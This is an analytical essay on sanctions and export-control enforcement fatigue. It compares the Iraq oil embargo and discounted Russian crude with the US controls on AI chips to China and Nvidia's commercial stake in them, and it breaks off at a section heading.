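# Would AI's commercial and strategic value speed enforcement fatigue?

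## What enforcement fatigue is and what it would mean for AI

Enforcement fatigue is the decline over time in states' willingness to bear the burden of enforcing a rule they agreed to enforce, such as a trade sanction, an export control or an arms limit. The states whose joint action makes the rule effective form an enforcement coalition. Every year they enforce it, exporters lose sales, prosecutors and customs officers spend time on cases, and diplomats use up goodwill pressing partners to comply. An early example of fatigue is the League of Nations' response to Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935. The League's sanctions damaged the Italian economy but did not stop the invasion, and, as Iacoviello recounts in *International Economic Sanctions*, the member states lost their resolve and abandoned enforcement entirely.

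*Learning from the Sanctions Decade* (Cortright and Lopez, 2000) described this phenomenon among members of the UN Security Council as "sanctions fatigue". MERIP's *The Politics of Consensus in the Gulf* (2000) used "sanctions exhaustion" for the mood that Iraq exploited to split the coalition against it.

The problem is newer for AI. The United States and some of its allies restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and researchers have proposed treaties under which the leading powers would limit AI development at home. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, is worth a great deal of money and may matter greatly in war. Because of that value, a state gives up more by enforcing restrictions, but it also stands to lose more if a rival gets the technology. It is therefore unclear whether a coalition restricting AI would tire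 sooner than one restricting oil.

### How a coalition wears out

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) treats enforcement as a prisoners' dilemma, in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each does better still by defecting while the others cooperate. Every member of a sanctions coalition benefits politically from punishing the target. A member that resumes trade keeps that benefit, because the others are still enforcing, and also earns the profits they have given up. Those profits grow with the size of the coalition, because a target with few remaining suppliers will pay more to any member that resumes trade.

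The pressure to lift sanctions grows over time. Industries that relied on the trade push their government to reopen it, and other exporters who dislike trade restrictions join them. If the target has not changed its behaviour, opponents can also argue that the sanctions do not work. Drezner also describes a contagion effect, in which each member that leaves gives the others less reason to stay.

The American grain embargo of 1980 followed this pattern. President Carter announced it in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and eight days later Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community pledged to limit their own sales. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price. Argentina pulled out, and in April it signed a five-year supply deal. Australia and then Canada increased their sales, the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes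 of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office. Argentina is a poor example of fatigue because it had enforced almost nothing before it left. Australia and Canada are better examples because they kept their pledges for a while before abandoning them.

### What it is not

Enforcement fatigue is different from smuggling. Drezner separates "sanctions busting" by private traders from "backsliding" by governments, and the two can move in opposite directions. Six months after the Security Council imposed trade sanctions on Yugoslavia in May 1992, trade across the Serbian border was still brisk. The Council became more willing to enforce the sanctions, and responded with customs inspectors, a maritime exclusion zone and a freeze on Serbian assets. Evasion becomes defection only when a government knows about it and allows it. Evasion can still lead to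 defection, because Drezner argues that a state unable to stop illicit trade has an added reason to legalise it.

A deliberate change of policy is also different from fatigue. Most of the states that sanctioned South Africa kept their measures until the last parts of apartheid had gone, then lifted them because they had achieved their aim. A government may also decide that a rule was a mistake from the start. Fatigue means that a government still supports the rule's purpose but is no longer willing to accept the burden of enforcing it. Outsiders will often struggle to tell the difference, because a government has good reason to present fatigue as a new strategy. President Trump's December 2025 announcement that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), could be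 read as either fatigue or a deliberate change of policy.

Finally, some rules fail without any decline in support, because they had none to begin with. Cortright and Lopez found that the UN made no effort to enforce its arms embargoes on Somalia, Liberia and Rwanda in the 1990s. In the Somali case, the Security Council had to pass a resolution asking its own sanctions committee to do its job.

### The signs

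Nobody can directly observe willingness to enforce, so a measure of fatigue has to rely on behavior. The main signs are more exceptions, slower investigations, weaker penalties and open calls for repeal.

Exceptions are the easiest sign of fatigue to count. In May 2026 the United States issued temporary waivers for purchases of Russian and even Iranian oil, to contain the cost of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide* (Peez, 2026) argues that the Russian waiver weakened sanctions the allies had built together. It also notes that Slovakia's government and Hungary's former government have tried to soften the European Union's measures.

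Chip controls show several of the other signs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the US Justice Department began investigating in 2022 whether the toolmaker Applied Materials had supplied a restricted Chinese chipmaker through South Korea, and the case was still open three years later. The same report cites press accounts that officials held back new measures during tariff talks with Beijing, and records calls from some interested parties to remove the controls on advanced chips. As a further sign, CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a 2026 commentary from a Washington think tank, describes the departure of long-serving American negotiators and a sharp cut in staff contact with foreign governments.

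Each sign also has an innocent explanation. An investigation may drag because the evidence is abroad. The first American chip rule included a temporary general licence from the start to protect supply chains, so exceptions are weak evidence of fatigue until they multiply. Some evidence also points away from fatigue. In July 2025 the American firm Cadence Design Systems pleaded guilty to selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university and paid a substantial penalty of about $213 million. Complaints are weaker evidence of fatigue than any of these signs. Cortright and Lopez point out that many of the states that spoke out against the Iraq sanctions in the late 1990s went on enforcing the embargo.

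### Denial coalitions and restraint agreements

A denial coalition is a group of states that together withhold a technology or trade from a rival. For example, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan act as a denial coalition when they restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China.

A restraint agreement is a pact in which rivals, including the leading AI powers, limit their own AI development. None exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals including a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would cap the computing operations that developers may perform and enforce the cap through licences and chip registries. If the United States and China both signed something like it, each would accept a limit on its own companies' computing.

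A state that defects from a denial coalition earns export revenue by selling what the coalition restricts, whereas one that defects from a restraint agreement builds the restricted AI system and gains the system itself, perhaps along with a lead over everyone who complied. Members of a denial coalition mostly police their own exporters, but parties to a restraint agreement would have to police their own developers while also watching a rival they distrust.

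Some proposals combine restraint by members with denial of technology to outsiders. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their domestic regulation of frontier AI.

### Why the restrictions fall on chips

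Developers train a frontier model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips in data centres, and they need more of the same chips to serve the finished model to users. This computing power is usually called compute. According to Belfield, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. Ansari argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large training runs need power-hungry sites that others can detect, governments can stop buyers from getting the chips, and inspectors could in principle count the operations.

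Very few companies make the chips. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* explains. Other essential tools come from Tokyo Electron in Japan and from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. Belfield compares the AI supply chain, where many steps have one to three manufacturers, with the nuclear trade, where each sensitive item has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

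A chip coalition can therefore be small, which by Drezner's reasoning makes it easier to monitor. But each member also matters more. Argentina was one of several grain sellers, whereas a Dutch defection would reopen the entire supply of ASML's most advanced machines.

### The American controls since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and the means of making them. Sellers would need an export licence, which is government permission to sell a controlled item abroad. For equipment going to advanced chip factories under Chinese ownership, BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced a "presumption of denial". Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, chips for Chinese customers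 that fell just below the new threshold, and in October 2023 BIS changed the threshold to cover them. After talks with Washington, the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own licence requirements for chipmaking machines in 2023. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* traces how the American restrictions moved from chips to the tools that make them and then to the components of those tools. In December 2024 BIS added 140 Chinese entities to its list of restricted buyers and extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on. On 15 January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide scheme that exempted 18 close partners, set allocations of computing power for most other countries and presumed denial for China, Russia and North Korea.

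Loosening and tightening have alternated since then, which does not look like a steady slide into fatigue. The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns remote access, where a customer rents AI chips and uses them over a network without possessing them. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long-term expansion of the controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

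### What chip controls can reveal about an AI treaty

These controls are the closest current evidence on AI enforcement because no other restriction on AI has meant asking several governments to forgo so much revenue for so long. They have run for four years under two presidents, and they rely on the same bottlenecks as a compute treaty would. Belfield calls them the beginnings of "a de facto non-proliferation regime". The comparison has three serious limits, which do not all bias the result in the same direction.

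The chip controls are national law, and allies have only partly aligned with them. BIS acted under an American statute of 2018 and, by its own account, "briefed and consulted" its allies. Most allies lack equivalents of the main American tools, such as the power to restrict foreign-made goods that contain American technology. Many of them rely on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country export control forum that forbids controls directed against a particular state and can take up to three years to add an item to its lists. In Drezner's statistical study, the fragile coalitions were those without the backing of an international organisation. Organisations helped by compensating wavering members, reassuring each government that the others were holding firm and giving leaders cover against domestic pressure. In this respect, the chip record probably understates how durable a treaty with a working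 agency would be.

The controls also bind chip sellers, not AI developers. American laboratories may train models as large as they like. The Chinese company DeepSeek broke no pledge by training its R1 model on H800 chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until BIS restricted them in October 2023. The record therefore shows how governments behave when they have to give up chip sales, but it is little evidence of whether they would give up building models. If building models is worth more than selling chips, a restraint agreement would face stronger pressure to relax enforcement than any seen with the chip controls.

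China also never consented to the controls, so it has no promise to keep, does not accept inspections as part of a bargain, and receives no matching restraint from the United States. Ansari notes that the controls provide no means to verify how a buyer uses a chip after the sale or to detect diversion through third countries. A treaty could provide both, although the hardware methods that would best verify compliance are also the least mature. But a country that signs a treaty can also withdraw from it.

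### What has to be measured

A rough inequality shows how the pressures fit together. A member keeps enforcing as long as

G < p × L

where G is its gain from defecting, L is the loss it would suffer if the coalition collapsed, and p is the chance that its own defection would cause the collapse. Fatigue sets in when G rises or when p × L falls. For Argentina in 1980, G was a 25 percent premium on its grain, and L was small, because Soviet troops in Afghanistan posed little danger to Argentina. The inequality also accounts for contagion. A member that expects the coalition to fall apart anyway has a p close to zero, and then even a modest G is enough.

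The distribution of gains matters as much as their size. Gains are concentrated when a few actors receive most of them and diffuse when many actors each receive a little. A company that stands to earn billions from a single licence will spend heavily to get it, while a small saving for each of millions of motorists influences governments mainly through elections.

The longer a violation goes undetected, the more the defector can gain before anyone reacts. In a restraint agreement, the delay also uses up part of the response window, the time a state has to act on a rival's secret violation before it becomes decisive. But Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of discovery deters a violator only if the violator expects the consequences to outweigh the gain, and those consequences depend on whether the injured states are still willing to impose them.

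The perceived threat is how much harm members expect if the rival obtains the technology or if AI escapes human control. It largely determines L. In a denial coalition, fear of the rival raises L and gives members a reason to keep enforcing. In a restraint agreement, the rival is a party, and the same fear can also raise G, because a state that expects the rival to cheat may decide to build the technology first.

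## What defecting from oil sanctions paid, and to whom

Oil sanctions provide unusually good evidence on G, the gain from defecting. Investigators used Iraqi ministry files and bank records to reconstruct who profited from the UN embargo on Iraq, and we can use market prices to estimate roughly how much buyers of Russian crude have saved since 2022. In both cases the gain was small relative to the receiving country's economy, but a few companies and individuals made a lot of money.

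### Iraq's oil-for-food trade

The Security Council banned trade with Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990. From December 1996, the Oil-for-Food Programme let Baghdad sell crude again under supervision. The UN approved the price, buyers paid into a UN-controlled escrow account, and Iraq could spend the money only on food, medicine and other purposes that the Council allowed. The Independent Inquiry Committee, led by former US Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, later investigated the programme. Its final report, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), put Iraq's oil sales to 248 companies at $64.2 billion and its purchases of goods from 3,614 companies at $34.5 billion. Baghdad also took in $1.8 billion of illicit income, about $229 million from surcharges on oil and the rest from kickbacks by suppliers of goods.

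The illicit income was about 1.8 percent of the combined trade of $98.7 billion. The rate was about 0.4 percent on oil and 4.5 percent on goods. These percentages measure what Iraq collected, not what defectors earned. Most of the trade was lawful. A Russian company, for example, broke no rule if it bought Iraqi crude at the approved price and paid nothing more.

Iraq probably collected more from buyers than the surcharges Volcker's team counted. Hsieh and Moretti (2006), in *Did Iraq Cheat the United Nations?*, compared the price of Iraqi crude with that of close substitutes before and during the programme. They found that Iraq had underpriced its oil, and their central estimate was that this let it collect $1.3 billion in bribes from buyers. That is 2 percent of oil revenue and more than five times the Volcker total. An estimate from prices can include payments that left no paper trail,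 but it depends on choosing the right substitutes.

Iraq made much more illegal money outside the programme. A CIA investigation led by the weapons inspector Charles Duelfer, summarised in the Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ*, put the country's illegal revenue between 1990 and 2003 at about $11 billion. Some $8 billion of this came from oil sales and other trade with Jordan, Turkey, Egypt and Syria. Much of that trade ran under formal protocols between governments, so it was defection by states and not just smuggling. Washington tolerated part of this trade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, successive administrations issued annual waivers that spared Turkey and Jordan from American penalties for violating the embargo.

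### How Iraq bought support

Iraq's leverage came from its right to choose its own buyers. In the programme's first six months, the oil ministry would sell to any company that could send a tanker. An American firm, Coastal Petroleum, was the first to send one, and BP, Shell and Chevron soon followed. But by mid-1998, a council under Vice President Taha Yassin Ramadan was choosing the buyers, and Saddam Hussein approved the final lists. The council refused direct sales to American, British and Japanese companies because their governments opposed lifting the sanctions. It favoured companies from Russia, France and China, which all held permanent seats on the Security Council and wanted the sanctions lifted.

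Russian companies bought $19.3 billion of oil, almost a third of the total, and French companies came second. Iraq had earlier tried to soften Washington's policy the same way, by allocating oil to American companies. When Ramadan saw no change, he gave that oil to Russian companies instead.

Iraq also made "special" allocations to politicians, parties and campaigners who supported its position. Few of them knew anything about trading oil, so they relied on intermediaries:

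1. A senior Iraqi official granted a politician the right to buy a certain quantity of crude.
2. The politician nominated a company, often a little-known one, to sign the contract with Iraq's state oil marketer at the UN's official price.
3. That company resold the oil to an established trader for more than the official price.
4. The politician and the intermediary shared the premium.

According to the Duelfer investigation, holders of these allocations could earn 10 to 35 cents a barrel on top of the normal market profit. Duelfer's list attributes 53 million barrels to Vladimir Zhirinovsky, the leader of Russia's Liberal Democratic Party, and companies associated with his party. At those margins, the allocations would be worth roughly $5 million to $19 million. Zhirinovsky denied any wrongdoing (RFE/RL 2005).

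The Russian state helped distribute the oil. At the start of each phase, its energy ministry generally sent Baghdad a proposed list of Russian buyers and quantities. This allowed the government to reward Russian companies with oil that Iraq had allocated for its own political reasons.

It is harder to show that the oil changed any government's policy. *Oil for What?* (2005), a statistical study of the contracts, found that countries on the Security Council received more contracts, and more valuable ones, and that recipients were more likely to vote in Iraq's favor. But Iraq was also more likely to give contracts to Council members that had already supported it, so some of the correlation reflects rewards for past support. According to the study, it may never be possible to prove that oil was traded for votes.

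### The surcharge

In the autumn of 2000 Iraq began to demand money from its buyers as well as political support. It told them to pay a surcharge, starting at 10 cents a barrel, outside the escrow account. The money went to Iraqi-controlled bank accounts in Jordan and Lebanon, or in cash to Iraqi embassies. More than $52 million passed through the embassy in Moscow alone, according to RFE/RL.

The intermediaries made the surcharge easy to hide. If, for example, a trader paid 50 cents a barrel above the official price, the intermediary could send 25 cents to Iraq and keep 25 as commission, while the trader's contract stated that nobody had paid a surcharge. The UN saw only the name of the company that had signed with Iraq and could not tell from the contract who controlled the purchase or benefited from it.

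At the end of 2000 Iraq tried to raise the surcharge to 50 cents. UN officials warned buyers that paying any surcharge was illegal, and many regular customers stopped buying. Iraq quickly cut the rate to 30 cents for oil going to North America and 25 cents for oil going elsewhere, but demand stayed weak. Four trading groups, Bayoil, Taurus, Glencore and Vitol, then financed more than 60 percent of the crude sold in that phase. All four denied knowingly paying surcharges to the Iraqi government.

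Margins were so thin that an extra few dimes a barrel drove away most of the market. Iraq could win friends by selling oil cheaply only if those friends kept the profit, and the surcharge took much of it back. French purchases fell sharply once the surcharges began, and during the crisis companies registered in Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Italy and Malaysia displaced buyers from France and China.

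Enforcement eventually ended the scheme. From the autumn of 2001, some members of the Council's sanctions committee insisted on setting oil prices retroactively, so buyers could no longer count on a cheap official price when a tanker loaded. Demand fell, and a year later Iraq dropped the surcharge. The sanctions were by then twelve years old. Even that late, fatigue among some members evidently did not stop others from tightening the parts they controlled.

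### Oilfields that would pay later

Iraq's most valuable offer was the right to develop its oilfields, but no deal could legally start until the UN lifted its sanctions. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Losing Support in ‘Containing’ Iraq and Iran* reported in 1997 that Baghdad had signed agreements with Russian and Chinese companies to develop two oilfields and was close to deals with the French companies Total and Elf Aquitaine. Iraq said it was negotiating with 40 companies from 20 countries and that new fields could triple its output to 6 million barrels a day.

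The largest Russian agreement covered the West Qurna field. The Washington Institute's *Oil Business and Future Iraqi Sanctions* valued it at about $4 billion. The Russian partners were Lukoil, Zarubezhneft and Machinoimport, and the terms required Russia to spend $200 million while sanctions were in place. A company that had spent money on a field had a further reason to want sanctions lifted. Iraq's old debts gave Russia a similar reason. In 2000 the Russian foreign minister told the UN that Iraq owed his country more than $7.8 billion, which it could not repay under the embargo.

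These sums were far larger than the profits available at the time. Duelfer's list covers about 4.1 billion barrels, with some 30 percent allocated to Russian recipients. Even if they had lifted every barrel, their extra profit at 10 to 35 cents a barrel would have been $120 million to $430 million. The oilfield agreement and the debt together were worth at least 25 times as much on paper, although a contract's stated value is not its profit and Iraq might never have paid.

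Unlike a bribe, a deferred contract gives its holder a strong reason to seek the embargo's repeal but no reason to break it. A coalition member in this position can therefore serve its interests by continuing to enforce the embargo while arguing for its repeal.

The Council's unity weakened over the same years. Sarah Graham-Brown, writing for MERIP in 1995, described how France and Russia, generally with Chinese support, encouraged Iraq to seek a full lifting of sanctions while they discussed new oilfields with it. In October 1997 all three abstained on a resolution about Iraq's failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors, and they abstained again in December 1999 when the Council set up a new inspection body. Money was only one of the causes; MERIP's later account gives as much weight to the suffering of Iraqi civilians and to resentment of American bombing, and suggests that the coalition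 might have broken up without any Iraqi effort. The United States and Britain could still veto any repeal, so the embargo remained legally in force while compliance declined. Saddam Hussein predicted in January 2000 that the embargo would "corrode by itself", in a speech quoted at the start of *Regime Finance and Procurement*, the Duelfer report's chapter on money.

### What Russian oil saves India

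After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions shifted its oil exports from Europe towards Asia. India and China never joined those sanctions, so neither has defected, but their purchases indicate what a member might gain by leaving. Since December 2022, China has bought 50 percent of Russia's crude exports and India 37 percent, according to research cited in *India's imports of Russian crude dip in Sep amid price rise* (Rao, 2026).

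A simple estimate of an importer's gain is

annual gain = discount per barrel × barrels per day × 365

At the end of November 2026, Urals, Russia's main export grade, was selling in India for $5.60 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. Charter'97's *The Kremlin's Oil Revenues Have Plummeted Due To India's Stance* (2026) reports that discount and an import volume of about 1.7 million barrels a day. Together they imply a gain of about $3.5 billion a year, less than a tenth of one percent of India's roughly $4 trillion GDP. The gain varies a good deal with the discount, as the table below shows. The early November discount comes from The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026). The last row is hypothetical and combines a $10 discount with India's record monthly import volume, from July 2026.

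| Case | Discount per barrel | Barrels per day | Annual gain | Share of India's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 2026 | $2.25 | 1.8 million | $1.5 billion | 0.04% |
| Late November 2026 | $5.60 | 1.7 million | $3.5 billion | 0.09% |
| Hypothetical high case | $10.00 | 2.8 million | $10.2 billion | 0.26% |

Even these figures may be too high, because they compare Russian crude with Brent rather than with the cheapest alternative that Indian refineries can use, which is often oil from the Persian Gulf. gCaptain's *India Shuns Costly Russian Oil as Middle East Flows Recover* (2026) reported that in early October Russian sellers were asking more than $10 a barrel above Brent, almost the same as for Middle Eastern grades. In late November Urals still cost more than Dubai, the Gulf benchmark, while Iraqi and Saudi crude sold for less than Dubai, according to the Ukrainian article *Мінус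 40% від літнього рекорду* (2026). At such prices India would have saved little or nothing by choosing Russian oil.

Competition among buyers helps explain why the discount shrinks. Chinese refiners had lost some access to Iranian oil and were buying more Russian oil, which pushed up the price for Indian refiners. The reward for ignoring oil sanctions therefore falls as more countries ignore them, if the seller has enough customers to choose from.

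In a shortage, the formula instead understates the gain from buying sanctioned oil. India's Russian imports peaked in July, when the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz made Gulf supplies scarce. An importer in that position needs the oil itself, and refusing it could cost far more than the discount. Refusal by a large importer would also raise the world price for other buyers, an increase that Washington's May 2026 waivers were meant to limit.

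The ordinary gain is so small that a modest penalty could outweigh it. In September 2026 President Trump signed a law that threatened tariffs on countries that buy Russian oil, and Indian refiners were already cutting their purchases as the threat grew. He then waived many of the measures a day before they were due to take effect. But price seems to have mattered more to the refiners than the threat. People familiar with the trade told Bloomberg that New Delhi had not asked refiners to cut back because of the tariff risk.

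### Who keeps the discount

The discount on Russian oil is much larger at Russian ports than on delivery to India. In the first week of November, sellers offered Urals at $31 below Brent in the Baltic and $33 below in the Black Sea. For delivery to India's west coast, the discount was $2.25, less than a tenth as much. Using the port discount in the formula would put India's gain at about $20 billion a year, which is far too high.

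In late November, Urals cost $66.20 at Russia's western ports and $93.07 in India. The gap of nearly $27 went to shipping and intermediaries. At 1.7 million barrels a day, it would come to $46 million a day, almost five times what India saved against Brent. Much of this covers real costs, and freight rates were exceptionally high that autumn. Some of it may return to Russia through shippers and traders under Russian control, though Charter'97 notes that the amount is unclear.

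Refiners receive the rest first. Large buyers in India include Reliance, a private company; the state-controlled Indian Oil Corporation; and Nayara Energy, in which the Russian oil company Rosneft has long held a large stake. Who benefits after that depends on who owns the refinery and how the government sets fuel taxes and prices. Savings at Indian Oil can reach the treasury as dividends, while savings at Reliance go mainly to shareholders, and part of any profit at Nayara belongs to the Russian side. Refiners also export fuel, and Indian motorists gain nothing from cheap crude on those sales. Calculating the exact shares that go to refiners, the state and consumers would require company accounts for each cargo, so any confident percentage is doubtful.

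Even if refiners passed the whole $3.5 billion on to consumers, each of India's more than 1.4 billion people would gain only about $2.40 a year.

### Were the gains diffuse?

Breaking oil sanctions brought concentrated gains to traders and oilfield contractors, though the gains to consumers were diffuse. The common view that concentrated gains set the sale of restricted AI chips apart is therefore only partly right.

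In Iraq, a small share of the companies did a disproportionate share of the business. Thousands of companies sold goods under the programme, and Volcker's team found kickbacks connected with the contracts of 2,253 of them, although the companies did not always know. The team examined 23 companies or groups closely. These were fewer than one in a hundred of the suppliers, but they made 23 percent of the sales by value, and their contracts accounted for about a third of the illicit payments on goods. On the oil side, four trading groups dominated the market at the height of the surcharge crisis. Oilfield contracts were even more concentrated, because only a handful of companies could develop a field like West Qurna.

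The French bank BNP held the UN's escrow account, and it or its affiliates also issued about three-quarters of the letters of credit that financed oil purchases. The bank therefore had duties to the UN and paying customers among the traders. Volcker's team found no evidence that the bank knew of or approved the use of its accounts for surcharges, but faulted it for failing to investigate.

In the Russian trade, shippers, traders and a few refiners take most of the discount's value before it reaches consumers. The gains from reopening AI chip sales to China were even more concentrated, because Nvidia alone stood to earn much of the revenue, while the gains in oil are spread across several layers of companies. The profits also differ in kind, because an oil trader earns a thin margin on a commodity it can buy elsewhere.

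### What kept the stakes low

One barrel of oil can replace another of similar quality, so a defector gains only the difference in price between sanctioned and unsanctioned oil. India, for example, might pay more than $90 for a barrel of Russian crude and save a few dollars. This fungibility also weakens the sanctions, since Russian barrels that leave one market can displace other oil elsewhere.

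In practice, substitutes also limit the gain from defecting. India's imports of Russian crude fell from about 2.8 million barrels a day in July 2026 to 1.65 million in November, according to Prokerala's *India's Russian oil imports fall as refiners diversify sourcing* (2026). From October to November, its purchases from Saudi Arabia and Iraq rose from 1.03 million to 1.61 million barrels a day. India's total imports stayed strong throughout. Refineries cannot switch freely between all grades, and trouble on a major shipping route can increase reliance on sanctioned oil, as it did in July. Under normal conditions, though, an importer can give up a sanctioned supplier at moderate cost.

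Delay also reduces the value of oil less than that of many other goods, because a country can leave unsold oil in the ground and sell it later, perhaps at a better price. The companies waiting for Iraqi fields were delayed, but the oil they hoped to develop was still there. Even so, at an interest rate of 10 percent, a payment that arrives five years late has lost about 38 percent of its value, and a government short of cash may be unable to wait at all. Oil sanctions produce fatigue partly because the oil remains available while those waiting for it grow more impatient each year.

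## What selling restricted AI chips pays, and to whom

The oil sanctions on Iraq and Russia targeted sellers, while chip controls target a buyer, China. The companies tempted to break the oil sanctions were the sellers' customers and the intermediaries between them. The company with the most to gain from supplying China with chips is Nvidia, which answers to the same government that leads the coalition. The gain from relaxing the controls, G in the earlier inequality, therefore goes first to one American company.

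### Nvidia's stake in China

*Nvidia resumes China AI chip sales amid U.S. policy reversal* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China, or 13 percent of its revenue, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The controls were already more than two years old, but Nvidia had kept much of the market by designing weaker chips, most recently the H20, that fell below the American thresholds. In April 2025 Washington restricted the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory.

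Nvidia thought it could earn far more. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, called China a $50 billion opportunity for that year if Nvidia could offer competitive products there (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*). Huang was campaigning for access to the market and had a strong incentive to pick a high number, so the figure is best treated as an upper estimate for 2025, though demand for AI chips has grown a great deal since.

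Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was an unusually high 74.8 percent in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At that margin, $17 billion of sales yields about $12.7 billion of gross profit, and $50 billion yields about $37 billion. The margin on chips for China may be lower, and the US government imposes a 25 percent charge on the sales it now allows.

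The $37 billion from selling chips to China would be about 0.1 percent of US GDP. India's savings on sanctioned Russian crude in late November 2026 were a similarly small share of its GDP, 0.09 percent. The difference is that most of the $37 billion would go to a single company.

Nvidia's share price is a second measure of what these sales are worth. The shares rose 3.9 percent on the day in July 2025 when the company said it would resume H20 sales. Nvidia had just reached a value of $4 trillion, so the rise was worth roughly $150 billion to its shareholders. Other news may have contributed, and investors may have overestimated the sales that would follow. Still, nothing in the oil cases compares with a one-day gain of that size for one company's shareholders.

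### Why China's share of revenue fell

In November 2026 Nvidia disclosed $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the latest quarter, all of them data centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. These sales made up about 2 percent of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion that quarter.

Growth elsewhere, rather than the controls, explains most of the drop from 13 percent to 2 percent. If Nvidia had still been earning $17 billion a year in China, or $4.25 billion a quarter, that would have made up only 3.7 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the 13 percent includes everything Nvidia sold in China and the 2 percent includes only licensed Hopper products.

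Nvidia's figures for mid-2025 allow a more consistent comparison. Quarterly sales to customers with a billing address in China fell from $3.7 billion to $2.8 billion over a year, while total revenue rose 56 percent to $46.7 billion. China's share fell from about 12 percent to 6 percent. If sales elsewhere had not grown, it would have fallen to about 9 percent, so lower sales to China and growth elsewhere each account for roughly half of the decline. However, the chips may not go to the billing address. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion that quarter, and Nvidia said that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere".

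Nvidia has now given up even the $2.4 billion, at least for a time. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why. The company still expected record revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, without any from data centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

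China's import restrictions now also limit what sellers gain from exceptions to the US controls. The US had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Most of them cannot be part of the $2.4 billion, which would come to only $4,000 a chip if it covered them all.

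### When another customer will take the chip

Lost sales in China overstate Nvidia's loss if it can sell the same chips to somebody else. Suppose a chip costs $7,500 to make and would sell in China for $30,000. If an American cloud company will pay $30,000 for it, withholding it from China costs Nvidia nothing. If the best alternative offer is $27,000, the loss is $3,000. Only if there is no other buyer does Nvidia lose the full margin of $22,500. More generally,

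average loss per chip = s × (Pc − Pe) + (1 − s) × (Pc − c)

where s is the share of withheld chips that find another buyer, Pc is the price in China, Pe is the price elsewhere and c is the cost of making the chip. Applied to Huang's $50 billion, with equal prices everywhere and s at 80 percent, the annual loss of gross profit falls from $37 billion to about $7.5 billion.

IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that if chip supply cannot expand to meet demand, sales to China leave fewer chips for customers in the United States and elsewhere. Large cloud operators, which brought Nvidia $60.1 billion in the latest quarter, would then have a commercial reason to support the controls and oppose exceptions. When chips are plentiful, that reason disappears and Nvidia's losses from the controls grow.

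Supply of Nvidia's newest chips was probably tight in 2025 and 2026, although the evidence is indirect. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026 while its gross margin rose slightly, from 73.4 to 74.8 percent. A company struggling to find buyers would normally have cut its prices. Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, which suggests it wanted much more capacity than it had. Neither fact proves a shortage, since strong demand with just enough supply would produce similar figures.

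Older and specially designed chips were different. Nvidia made the H20 for China, and the $5.5 billion write-down shows that it could not simply sell that stock elsewhere. Other customers could use the H200s in Hong Kong, which are general-purpose chips, yet hundreds of thousands were waiting for Chinese approval. Either their owners expected a better price in China or the shortage did not extend to that generation. The possible loss on chips already made is also larger than in the formula, because the manufacturer has already spent c.

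In a shortage, Nvidia can order more capacity and serve both markets within a year or two, so a closed market costs it sales that it could have planned for. Nvidia also has $390 billion of supply commitments, about 13 times what its products cost it in the latest quarter. If AI spending slowed before it had sold what it had promised to buy, a large market closed by government order would look much more attractive. Pressure for exceptions may therefore be strongest in a slump. The controls probably cost Nvidia less during the boom of 2025 and 2026 than they would in an ordinary market, yet the company campaigned persistently against them.

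### What the buyer gains

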